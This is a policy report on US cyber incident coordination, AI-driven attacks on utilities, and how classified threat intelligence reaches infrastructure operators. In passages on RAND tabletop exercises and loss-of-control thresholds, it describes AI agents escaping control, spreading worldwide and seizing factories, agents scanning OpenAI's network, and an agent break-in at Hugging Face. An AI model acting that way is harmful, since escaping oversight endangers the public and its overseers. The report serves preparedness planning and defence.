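The agencies agree on priorities and divide the work through the Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The group cannot command the agencies, which keep control of their own people and equipment. If they disagree, it can only refer the dispute to the White House. If an attack also causes physical damage, the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) requires a combined group that includes the agency handling the damage.

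The government formed such a group in December 2020, after Russian hackers had reached federal agencies through software from the company SolarWinds. Lawmakers complained that the response was disjointed, and the White House did not name a leader for it until February 2021, as Pomerleau (2021) reported in *White House names leader for SolarWinds hack response after criticism*. SolarWinds was an espionage case, so a slow start did less harm than it would in an attack on pumps and breakers.

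CISA has been slow to update the plan. It took comments on the draft until 14 February 2025, but its web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* still presented the update as a draft that August, and it does not appear to have issued a final version since. The White House also planned to re-examine the directive, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025), but it has announced no replacement.

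CISA, the agency at the centre of the plan, has also lost staff and influence. In October 2026 it was still recovering from major workforce cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*), although in June it had been preparing to hire hundreds of people (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*). The White House left CISA out of its new AI task force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). In November CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Nine days later, news broke that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was leaving after clashes with other officials over AI security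 (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*).

### CISA's playbook for AI incidents

In January 2025 CISA published the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which it wrote after two exercises with AI companies, other businesses and foreign partners. In it, CISA asks companies to voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses involving AI systems. A company should describe what happened, how it noticed, which AI system and model were involved, what technical traces it found and how widely CISA may share the report. CISA commits to checking the information, combining it with other reports, warning those at risk and, if necessary, bringing companies and agencies together to work on a fix.

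The playbook mainly covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model or stealing it. When AI agents attack a water utility that uses no AI, the checklist still helps the AI provider report what it sees, but it offers little help to the utility. The playbook also sets no deadlines and gives CISA no power to have an agent stopped.

CISA does not appear to have revised the playbook or reported using it in a real incident, but the government has started related work. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CISA to add AI to its general incident playbooks, and in 2026 officials previewed an "AI security collaboration framework", according to ExecutiveGov's *White House, CISA Preview Cyber Strategy, CIRCIA Update & AI Security Initiatives*.

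### A hostile state or a runaway AI?

RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed the decisions the president's advisers would face. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council. They began with a cyberattack by an unknown attacker on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, water and power, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The scenario then moved forward a week, and they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

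In every run, the players spent much of the opening turn discussing whether China was responsible. If it was, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. The players wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and China's immediate help in locking down networks if an AI had escaped control. The United States can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess would do harm as well as waste time. Uncertainty about further attacks also made the players favour more aggressive action.

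The players looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But the players did not know whether the government could shut down selected systems. Nor did they know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted backup systems, a prepared channel to Beijing and, in one run, communications that a runaway AI could not have compromised.

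The exercise is better evidence of what officials lack than of how they would decide. RAND staff and other analysts filled 33 of the 50 seats, and in one run only one of the 12 players was a current or former official. The players also learned from the script in the second turn that an AI was responsible, so they never had to decide how much proof they needed. After the Hugging Face break-in ended, the two companies took a week to match their evidence, even though the agents' owner was willing to admit that the agents were its own. A hostile government could falsely claim that its agents had escaped, or it could lose control of agents it had launched, in which case both explanations, a deliberate attack and an escape, would be partly true.

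### Thresholds and a control centre

Three months before the exercise report, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and AI developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers would write and rehearse escalation procedures and prepare fast ways to contain a model. Governments would consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and track large computing resources.

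OpenAI's experience supports the emphasis on thresholds. On 27 June 2026, its staff saw agents scanning the company's network and let the test continue. A duty to report incidents would not have helped that day, because the staff did not think the scanning was an incident.

Without agreed triggers, senior officials in three European exercises also spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. RAND Europe ran the exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the British AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. Each exercise put 15 to 20 officials in charge of a crisis in which criminals exploited a government-backed AI model (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The best triggers are therefore facts that officials can establish in the opening hours, such as the number of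 operators hit and the services lost, rather than the attacker's identity.

CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by Andrew Faulhaber, points out that CISA is the national coordinator but has no clear power to direct other agencies. Faulhaber proposes a more authoritative lead agency, an expanded JCDC and a physical operations centre where CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy, the military, the intelligence agencies and state and local governments would sit together. People in one room can keep working when an attack has disrupted phones and email.

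A stronger lead could settle conflicts between agencies, such as when the FBI wants to watch an attacker and CISA wants to warn the victims. The operations centre would help less in the first hours of a fast attack unless duty officers with authority to act were already there, because officials called in on a weekend night would arrive too late. Giving an agency new authority would achieve little if it lacked the staff to use it.

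### An illustration: 200 utilities in one night

The scenario below is an illustration, and its figures are assumptions. No known attack has been as broad. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) explains that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. Sulmeyer expects AI to change each of the three factors that have limited them, some more than others.

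At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, AI agents attack 200 American water, electricity and gas utilities through a remote-access product they all use. Half of the attacks gain control of the utility's office network within three hours, with the same constant chance of success as in the earlier containment example. No utility stops its attackers until a national warning arrives. This assumption is pessimistic, because utilities with good night staff would stop some of the attacks sooner.

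| Time | Utilities lost | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | 41 | The first alarms sound. Many small utilities have nobody awake to see them. |
| 5 a.m. | 100 | The water and electricity ISACs each have several reports but have not compared them. |
| 6 a.m. | 121 | CISA links the reports and starts calling other agencies. |
| 8 a.m. | 150 | Senior officials discuss the severity level on a call. Some suspect China, and the FBI asks for time to collect evidence. |
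| 11 a.m. | 175 | The agencies agree on a text and publish a warning. |
| Noon | 180 | The remaining 20 utilities act on the warning and contain the attack. |
| Afternoon | 180 | A Cyber Unified Coordination Group meets. Far more utilities have asked for help than there are response teams. |

Two-thirds of the losses occur before CISA knows that the attacks are connected, and most of the rest occur while officials are talking. Calling each victim would not be much faster. Ten people making ten-minute calls would need more than three hours to reach 200 utilities, and they would first have to identify which utilities to call. If the warning relied on classified intelligence, officials would also have to approve its release to people without clearances.

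A utility that isolates its office network to contain an attack may lose its email and internet telephones just as CISA tries to reach it. Sites that disconnected during the 1988 Morris worm missed the fix in much the same way. If the agents control a utility's systems, they may also be able to read email about the response. Operators therefore need printed contact lists, mobile phones that do not depend on the office network, and access to CISA's emergency priority calling service.

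The number of responders becomes the main constraint after the first day. If 25 specialist teams are free and each needs three days to clear one utility, clearing 180 utilities would take 24 days. The federal fund can pay for more help, but training new responders takes more than a week.

An earlier warning shortens both the attack and the recovery. In the table below, the ISACs pass their reports to CISA automatically and CISA sends the warning at 4 a.m. The last row adds pre-authorised containment, so utilities act on the warning at once. The slower attack takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on the Zero Energy range.

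| Arrangement | Lost to the fast attack | Lost to the slower attack | Recovery from the fast attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning at 11 a.m., action by noon | 180 | 72 | 24 days |
| Warning at 4 a.m., action by 5 a.m. | 100 | 25 | 12 days |
| Warning at 4 a.m., immediate action | 74 | 17 | 9 days |

Even under the best of these arrangements, 74 utilities fall to the fast attack. The first victims have to rely on their own defences, and the national response can protect only utilities that still control their networks when the warning arrives.

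### Decisions to settle before the attack

CISA could decide in advance that its duty officer will send a warning as soon as two sectors report matching break-ins. The draft plan requires the agencies to agree on the severity level, but a technical warning can go out before they do. The FBI could agree beforehand on which kinds of detail the duty officer may release without asking, and on how long the FBI may withhold the rest.

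An early warning can be worthwhile even if the attack is unlikely to be real. In the earlier containment example, an operator lost $20 million if the attackers succeeded and $0.5 million if it isolated its office network needlessly. Warning the 200 utilities of a real attack at 4 a.m. instead of 11 a.m. would save 80 of them, avoiding $1.6 billion in losses. A false warning would cost $100 million if all 200 isolated their networks. The earlier warning is therefore worthwhile if the attack has more than about a 6% chance of being real.

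However, CISA would not know which 200 utilities were under attack. If 10,000 utilities isolated their office networks, they would lose about $5 billion, more than the warning could save even if the attack were certainly real. The duty officer should therefore recommend isolation only to users of the compromised product and ask everyone else to take cheap steps, such as requiring new sign-ins. The supplier's customer list would help CISA identify those users, so the agency should arrange access to such lists beforehand. Officials in the European exercises likewise found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings.

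The Cyber Unified Coordination Group could also start sooner. Any two agencies can request one, so CISA and the FBI could sign a standing request that takes effect when, say, 20 operators in two sectors report break-ins on the same day. Each agency would name deputies so that one is on call at all hours. Officials and operators could agree on which operators get response teams first. A sensible order would favour utilities that cannot run their plants by hand and that supply hospitals or many people, even if a richer utility called earlier.

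Officials need the facts of an attack before they can decide whether a foreign government is responsible, and a preset formula for military retaliation would be reckless. They can at least agree in advance that warnings, containment and repairs will go ahead while they investigate.

They should rehearse these rules against an opponent that reacts. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July in which an AI agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government in a game against members of two House committees. A similar agent could test the duty officers by attacking again while they are still on the first call.

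### The European Union's plan

The EU has settled more of this in advance. Its member governments adopted a new blueprint for cyber crises in June 2025, replacing one from 2017. National incident response teams exchange technical information through one network, and national cyber crisis authorities coordinate through another, EU-CyCLONe. These authorities also prepare decisions for political leaders, who use the same crisis arrangements as for other disasters. The blueprint also calls for regular joint exercises and secure communications that all participants can use.

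EU law defines a large-scale incident as one that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two member states. Officials can probably judge this faster than the "demonstrable harm" in the American directive, because a country knows when it has run out of response teams. EU law also requires important operators to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. A 2022 American law provides for reports within 72 hours. These deadlines are all far too long for an attack that lasts three hours, although the reports help investigators afterwards.

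The EU's most useful idea for the 200-utility scenario is its Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private response companies that the EU hires in advance and sends to countries that ask for help. The United States could sign similar contracts for its utilities. But a reserve works best when an attack is confined to a few places. If agents struck utilities across Europe at once, every government would ask for the same companies. The blueprint is also only a recommendation, and each member state is responsible for its own national security, so the EU, like CISA, lacks the authority to command a response.

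### Does AI need a procedure of its own?

CISA's advice of 30 November 2026 on AI attack tools appeared alongside alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. All of them described familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*). A special national procedure for AI therefore looks redundant. The American directive already covers any cyber incident, whatever its cause, and an AI attack requires the same agencies, operators and response teams as any other.

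A separate procedure for AI attacks could even cause harm. As with containment, responders would lose time working out whether the attacker was an AI. Agencies would also have to train for a second plan when CISA is already short of staff for the existing one.

Still, the existing plan has gaps that matter more when AI is involved. The draft update lists internet, cloud and managed service providers as companies that may see much of an attack, but not AI providers. Its section on finding the attackers covers identifying and prosecuting "perpetrating threat actors". With a runaway agent there may be nobody to prosecute, and the urgent task is to find and stop every copy of the model. Somani and colleagues also warn that firewalls and other conventional defences may not be enough against an AI that has gained control of significant resources.

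CISA could fill these gaps with an annex to the national plan, which already provides for plans on specific contingencies. The annex would list a 24-hour contact at each AI provider, state who may ask the provider to halt a model and what evidence the provider needs, and let officials record the attacker as "possibly uncontrolled" until they know more. Responders would start with the ordinary plan in every case and turn to the annex when they found signs of an AI agent.

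## How secret intelligence reaches an operator

In the example of the 200 utilities, CISA worked from the victims' own reports. An intelligence agency could sometimes warn utilities earlier. Suppose NSA analysts are reading a foreign hacking group's messages and learn the internet address of a server from which the group's AI agents will attack American water utilities. An engineer could block that address in a minute. But the address is classified to protect the NSA's access to those messages, so several officials have to make decisions before the engineer may see it.

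### From an intercepted message to a firewall rule

The agency that collected the intelligence, called the originator, controls most of the steps.

| Step | Who decides | Main rule | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The president sets priorities and the agencies pick targets | Executive Order 12333 | Nobody is watching the group |
| Analysis | The originator | Directives on writing and marking reports | Translation and checking |
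| Finding who is at risk | The originator, when another agency asks for names | Rules that protect Americans' identities | Reports hide company names |
| Approval to release | The originator | Intelligence Community Directive 209 | Up to 24 hours, or seven days for routine requests |
| Tearline or declassification | The originator | Directive 209, or Executive Order 13526 | Finding words that do not reveal the source |
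| Delivery | CISA, the FBI or the sector's agency | Executive Order 13636 and the 2015 information-sharing act | Too few cleared staff; slow distribution |
| Use | The operator | Its own procedures | No specialist on duty; vague advice |

Agencies can warn operators only about groups they watch. In *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief from President Trump's first term, Knake pointed out that Executive Order 12333 already tells intelligence planners to consider private companies' needs where appropriate. Many intelligence officials still see their job as informing the government. Knake proposed that operators request intelligence through a process in which the Department of Homeland Security would check each request, so that no company could use the NSA to spy on its competitors.

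After the analysts have translated and checked the messages, the originator decides how secret their report should be. *ICD 710*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive limits on distribution. One such limit, ORCON ("originator controlled"), requires recipients to get the originator's permission before passing the report on. CISA could therefore have a report containing the server's address but no right to send it to a utility.

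The intelligence report may also hide the victims' names. American companies count as "US persons", whose identities intelligence agencies often mask to protect their privacy, and other agencies have to request the names under set procedures. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) said they had found it difficult to learn the names of transport operators that attackers had targeted. The TSA could not warn a company without knowing its name.

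CISA is not an intelligence agency, so its parent department's intelligence office would normally ask the originator for a tearline, a part of the report that gives its substance without revealing sources and methods. ODNI's Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (September 2012), generally gives the originator seven days to answer a routine request. The limit is 24 hours for an urgent request, which must concern an imminent threat to Americans or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure. The requester may suggest wording, but only the originator can approve it. If the originator refuses the request, it must give reasons. The requester can then appeal to the head of the originating agency, and agency heads can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

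The directive generally requires originators to issue threat reports with tearlines, so in principle nobody should have to ask for one. Unevaluated reports that identify an American target or a method of attack must have unclassified tearlines. But originators may leave out several kinds of material, such as restricted information from a foreign government and sensitive compartmented information, which includes much signals intelligence. The server's address could well fall under this exception.

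The original report might describe a conversation between two members of the group on a particular day. The tearline might warn only that attackers may use the address against water utilities, and add that the source is "potentially credible". ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires the lowest classification that still protects the source, but a tearline can remain classified. A classified tearline reaches more people with clearances, but still not the engineer. Declassification removes the restrictions on sharing, so officials can publish the address.

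Delivering a warning can take longer than approving it. Members of an industry council told the GAO that the FBI had shared information in March 2022 about attacks on election officials in October 2021. Health officials said that the FBI and CISA sometimes took weeks to tell them about an incident in their sector. Operators also have to know what to do with a warning. One industry body described companies with 10 to 15 employees and few or no security specialists, and another complained that federal warnings could be vague.

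### A briefing, a report or a sealed box

Officials can describe a threat in a classified briefing to employees who have clearances. An operator without cleared staff cannot attend. Officials can give more detail in these briefings than in any public document, including the attackers' identity and likely next targets. In September 2025 CISA gave the GAO records of monthly classified briefings for operators. Such meetings help companies plan, but in most attacks operators will need information before the next one.

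A sanitised written report, such as the Siemens advisory, can reach every operator and the engineers who have to act on it, but it takes longer to approve and usually contains less detail. Companies may also learn little from it that they could not find elsewhere. Knake found that only about 130 companies used Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's free exchange of unclassified indicators, and suggested that the number was low because companies could buy similar data or find it in public sources.

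The government can also give secret indicators to an approved security company, which loads them into protected equipment and blocks matching traffic for its customers without showing them the indicators. The Department of Homeland Security offered this service from 2012 as Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. According to Knake, few customers joined, partly because they could not learn what the provider had blocked or why. The GAO found that about 15 organisations were taking part in October 2022 and that CISA planned to retire the service in fiscal 2024. CRISP, the energy industry's monitoring programme, and an earlier pilot for defence contractors used related methods.

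The sealed equipment can protect an operator that has no cleared staff, and nobody has to write a tearline first. But if the provider silently blocks a server, the operator does not learn of the attempted attack. AI agents often try several routes at once, so the operator would lose its best reason to search the rest of its network. It also cannot tell whether an unexplained fault in its systems comes from a mistaken block.

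### Why a cleared employee may have to stay silent

Suppose the head of security at a water utility has a clearance and learns the server's address at a briefing. The engineer who manages the firewall has no clearance, so telling the engineer would be an unauthorised disclosure, for which the head of security could lose the clearance and, in a serious case, be prosecuted. Entering the address into the firewall without telling anyone would also break the rules, because the firewall is an unclassified machine whose settings other staff and contractors can read.

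The head of security could order a general precaution, such as closing all remote access for the weekend. But the plant manager has to weigh the cost of that step against the probability of an attack, and may reasonably refuse because the head of security cannot explain why that probability has risen. An unusual order straight after a classified briefing may also reveal part of the secret.

Giving the engineer a clearance solves the problem only while that engineer is on duty. The utility would also have to clear the night shift, the deputies and any outside firm that manages its equipment. It would be more practical for officials to bring approved wording to the briefing, listing the steps cleared staff may request and the reasons they may give. The head of security could then pass on the instructions at once, even if the attackers' identity remained secret.

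### Clearances for private staff

Three of President Obama's executive orders set out how companies and their employees can receive classified threat intelligence. *Executive Order 13549* (2010) created a programme, led by the Department of Homeland Security, that governs how state, local, tribal and private organisations access classified information. According to Inside Defense, the order limits access to the Secret level unless the sponsoring agency finds, case by case, that someone needs higher access. If the NSA classified its report on the server as Top Secret, most cleared utility employees would still need a tearline.

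Executive Order 13636 (February 2013) directed agencies to produce unclassified reports about threats to specific targets and deliver them quickly. It also opened Enhanced Cybersecurity Services to every critical infrastructure sector and sped up clearances for operators' staff. Section 9 of the order created a list of operators where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. Executive Order 13691 (February 2015) encouraged new information-sharing organisations and gave the Department of Homeland Security a formal role in approving companies to hold classified information.

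These orders made clearances possible, but they remained hard to get. Knake wrote that the rules for companies outside the defence industry had languished since 2015. Many operators are partly foreign-owned, which counts against them under the usual rules, and many chief executives refuse a background investigation. The department also has to pay for each clearance, and new applicants lengthen an existing queue.

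Knake's main proposal was a classified computer network for operators, modelled on one that already serves defence contractors. Executives and directors would not need clearances, and the cyber intelligence teams at operators on the Section 9 list would get theirs first. Knake also suggested using companies' own background checks to speed up approvals. A network would deliver intelligence much faster than in-person briefings, though each company would need a secure place to read it. Knake conceded that giving more people access increases the risk of leaks like those by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. The proposal would help a large bank much more than a rural water utility, which could afford neither a secure room nor staff to monitor the network at night.

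### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress passed a law in December 2015 to encourage sharing in both directions. The law is also abbreviated CISA, but it is separate from the agency. Now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, it requires the heads of four departments and agencies to jointly issue procedures for sharing classified indicators in a timely way with company representatives who have clearances. The procedures must also cover indicators that can be declassified, and must ensure that the government can share in real time as far as secrecy allows. But the act sets no deadline for releasing a particular indicator, and no company has a right to receive one.

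Companies that receive indicators must obey any lawful limits on sharing them. Under a later part of the U.S. Code, the act also gives no immunity to anyone who mishandles classified information, so it would not protect the head of security in the earlier example.

The act mainly protects companies that share information themselves:

- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against a private company for sharing or receiving indicators in the way the act prescribes.
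- Competitors may exchange indicators and help one another against attacks without breaking antitrust law, but the act does not permit them to fix prices or divide markets (U.S. Code).
- Indicators that a company gives the government are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the company keeps its legal privileges and trade-secret protection.
- Regulators may not use the indicators to take action against a company's lawful activities, though they may use them in developing cybersecurity rules.

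A company must first remove personal information that it knows has nothing to do with the threat. The act creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning.

Congress let the act expire on 30 September 2025. Companies could still lawfully share information in many cases, but new exchanges lost the act's special protections (Mayer Brown, 2025). Earlier exchanges remained protected. The lapse may have made operators less willing to send information back, but it did not affect clearances or tearlines, which rest on executive orders and directives.

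Lawmakers have since renewed the act for short periods. A funding law of 12 November 2025 extended it to 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. After another gap of a few days, President Trump signed an extension on 3 February that ran to 30 September and applied retroactively from the original expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). This covered companies that had shared information during the gaps, but their lawyers could not have counted on it at the time. A further stopgap extended the act to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

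Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections until 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the act again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). Without it or a similar measure, the act will lapse at the end of 11 December.

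### What operators send back

The government also needs information from operators. The NSA may know the address of the attackers' server but need the utilities' logs to find out which utilities the server has contacted. To qualify for the act's protection, a company generally has to send indicators electronically through the Department of Homeland Security, which automatically passes them to other agencies. The company can still report a crime to the FBI or talk to its own regulator. Health officials complained to the GAO that the protection encourages companies to report to Homeland Security instead of the agency that knows their sector.

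CISA officials told the GAO that they received very few incident reports through the agency's voluntary system. Earlier reviews by government inspectors found that companies feared harm to their business and trouble with regulators, and did not understand how agencies would use and protect what they shared. Leatherman of the FBI has similarly complained about regulators and cautious lawyers. *Toward a Collaborative Cyber Defense and Enhanced Threat Intelligence Structure*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, adds fear of lawsuits and of damage to a company's reputation or share price.

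The act addresses only part of these fears. It protects indicators and defensive measures, but a full account of a break-in may include other facts, such as a manager's decision to postpone a repair. The act bars lawsuits over the sharing itself, but not over the break-in. A bank's customers can still sue it for losing their data, and the bank's lawyers may worry that a detailed report would help the customers' case.

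Companies also lost a protected forum in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, whose meetings were exempt from federal rules on open meetings and public records. *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, reports that oil and gas leaders then cancelled a meeting and refused to give the government the findings of a cyber working group because they no longer knew what they could safely share. As of February 2026, the department had not released details of a replacement.

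### The barriers that the GAO counted

For its 2023 report, the GAO interviewed officials at CISA, the FBI and 12 other federal agencies responsible for particular sectors. It also interviewed representatives of two ISACs, four industry councils, and a council of state and local governments. The auditors asked open-ended questions, grouped the answers and reported every barrier that at least a third of the 21 organizations had raised.

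| Barrier | Federal agencies (of 14) | Other bodies (of 7) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Limited funding and staff | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Late sharing | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Limited voluntary sharing by operators | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Information that operators cannot act on | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Weak relationships | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Secrecy tied with money as the most common complaint the GAO recorded. The counts show how many organisations raised each problem, not how much harm it did. Agencies and the other organisations also disagreed about who was at fault. Nine agencies complained that operators share too little, but none of the other organisations did. More than half of those organisations complained of information that operators could not use, compared with about a third of the agencies. The GAO spoke to organisations that represent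 operators rather than to individual companies, so it may have missed some of the problems that small utilities face.

Thirteen of the 14 agencies had taken first steps to reduce the barriers. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, had worked to get clearances for key people in the water industry. All 14 acknowledged that at least one barrier remained in their sector.

Neither of the GAO's two recommendations is complete, according to its tracking page. The GAO asked the National Cyber Director to measure whether the government's sharing initiatives achieve results. The director's office rejected this at first, then in December 2024 described plans to add such measures to its strategy. The GAO also asked CISA to assess whether the agencies' many sharing methods are the right mix and whether to retire some. CISA has added briefings but has not shown that it compared them with the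 existing methods. In November 2026, experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI.

### A time budget for an attack lasting hours

The following time budget compares four ways to get the server's address blocked. The approval times for routine and urgent requests are the limits in Directive 209, and the other times are assumptions. The provider has a standing agreement with the NSA to receive secret indicators. The prepared release uses approved wording, a duty officer who can issue it and a list of likely targets. As in the earlier examples, half of all fast attacks succeed within three hours and half of the slower ones within 15.4 hours, with a constant chance of success per hour. The NSA learns the address when the attack begins.

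| Step | Routine request | Urgent request | Provider with secret indicators | Prepared release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1 day | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Finding who is at risk | 2 days | 4 hours | Not needed | 15 minutes |
| Approval and tearline | 7 days | 24 hours | Not needed | 15 minutes |
| Delivery | 1 day | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Changing the firewall | 1 day | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
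| **Total** | **12 days** | **32 hours** | **2 hours 15 minutes** | **2 hours 45 minutes** |
| Fast attacks that succeed first | Nearly all | 99.9% | 41% | 47% |
| Slower attacks that succeed first | Nearly all | 76% | 10% | 12% |

An urgent request gives the originator 24 hours to respond, which is far too long for an attack that has already begun. If the originator used all of that time, 66% of the slower attacks would succeed first, even if every other step took no time. When a threat is imminent, however, the directive requires the originator to prepare the tearline immediately and within the time the requester specifies, so the department could ask for one in 15 minutes. The originator could meet that deadline only if it had suitable wording ready and someone on duty with the authority to approve it.

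The results are much better if the NSA learns of the attack beforehand. With one day's notice, using either the provider or the prepared release would get the address blocked before the attack began, but the urgent request would still be eight hours late. The urgent request would be in time with two days' notice, while a routine request would need almost two weeks' notice.

The provider is slightly faster than the prepared release but protects only its own customers, and only while the attackers keep using the same address. A prepared release can also describe how the agents get in, so operators still have something to look for after the address changes. An operator with nobody on duty at night would need software that can apply the warning automatically, because otherwise no one would act on it until morning.

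## Programmes that put secret intelligence to work for operators, and their results

In May 2011 the US government began giving secret descriptions of malicious software to the companies that carry defence contractors' internet traffic. Later programmes sent operators' data to analysts with access to secret intelligence, or moved people instead of data. Few of these programmes have published measurements of their results.

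### The defence industry pilot

Over the previous decade, hackers had copied terabytes of data from American defence companies, including details of aircraft electronics and satellite communications. The NSA could recognise some of the malicious programs by their signatures, which are patterns that a filter can match. If it had published the signatures, the attackers would have learned which of their programs to replace.

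The agency gave them to internet providers instead. The providers' filters scanned email and other traffic bound for the contractors, according to the Benton Institute's *NSA allies with Internet carriers to thwart cyber attacks against defense firms*, a summary of reporting from June 2011. The Pentagon did not name the participants. Dark Reading's *DOD Expanding Contractor Cybersecurity Program* cites a Washington Post report that listed AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink as the providers. The contractors included Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, CSC and SAIC.

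The Pentagon said it was not monitoring private communications, since the filters belonged to the providers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued for records of the pilot's legal basis. The documents it obtained cited a Bush administration presidential directive that EPIC was seeking in a separate case.

The Pentagon also commissioned Carnegie Mellon University to evaluate the pilot. The researchers found that internet providers could handle the NSA's data safely and that the government did not need to monitor private networks directly. They thought companies with weaker defences would benefit most. But the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* reports that the NSA's signatures were at first "stale when deployed" and that many stopped no threats that the companies would have missed.

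The study's best-known figure, reported in the press in January 2012, is that only two of the 52 cases of malicious activity the pilot detected came from NSA data that the companies did not already have. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the study, so outsiders cannot check how the researchers counted. Two out of 52 is about 4%, but with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%.

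The figure probably understates how much the signatures could help an ordinary operator. The participants were among the best-defended companies in the country, and a water utility would already have had far fewer of the signatures. The count also weights every detection equally, although an attack that only the NSA can recognise may be more dangerous than the other 50. However, stale signatures are a serious problem for any operator, because attackers replace indicators quickly.

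Eric Rosenbach, a Pentagon official, acknowledged that the study had revealed challenges and said the lessons would improve the programme. "We don't say it's perfect or it's bulletproof," he said in Raw Story's *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012). Defense Daily reported that the head of US Cyber Command also defended the pilot, arguing that companies do not always see when somebody is trying to get in.

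### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over the programme in February 2013, with orders to open it to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The NSA and other agencies supplied the indicators, which could be classified as high as Top Secret and include compartmented intelligence. Analysts at the department's computer emergency team checked the indicators by hand for relevance and personal information, then sent them to approved providers over a classified connection. DHS's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* explains that the providers used them to block malicious domain names and filter email.

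Customers bought the service from a provider on commercial terms, and DHS stayed out of the negotiations. In a DHS diagram of the programme, only optional statistics flow back to the government. The arrangement protected customers' privacy, but officials learned little about which indicators had stopped an attack.

*Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014), by the DHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, is the most detailed examination of the programme. It found that 40 organisations from only three sectors (defence, energy and communications) were taking part in May 2014. Two providers were operating, and none had joined since the department took over. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or to use the indicators on their own networks, but most lacked the necessary security, and vetting a company could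 take eight months.

Providers had little reason to pay for secure rooms and cleared staff without more customers, and customers had few providers to choose from. The department relied on providers to advertise the service and did not explain its benefits to operators directly.

The indicators were also disappointing. Providers received 50 to 60 of them three times a week. One provider told the inspectors that some were redundant, their format varied, and most were unclassified and available elsewhere. The emergency team could not check whether an indicator was accurate or unique to the programme. The inspectors concluded that the department needed a better system for tracking the data before it could accurately judge how effective the programme was.

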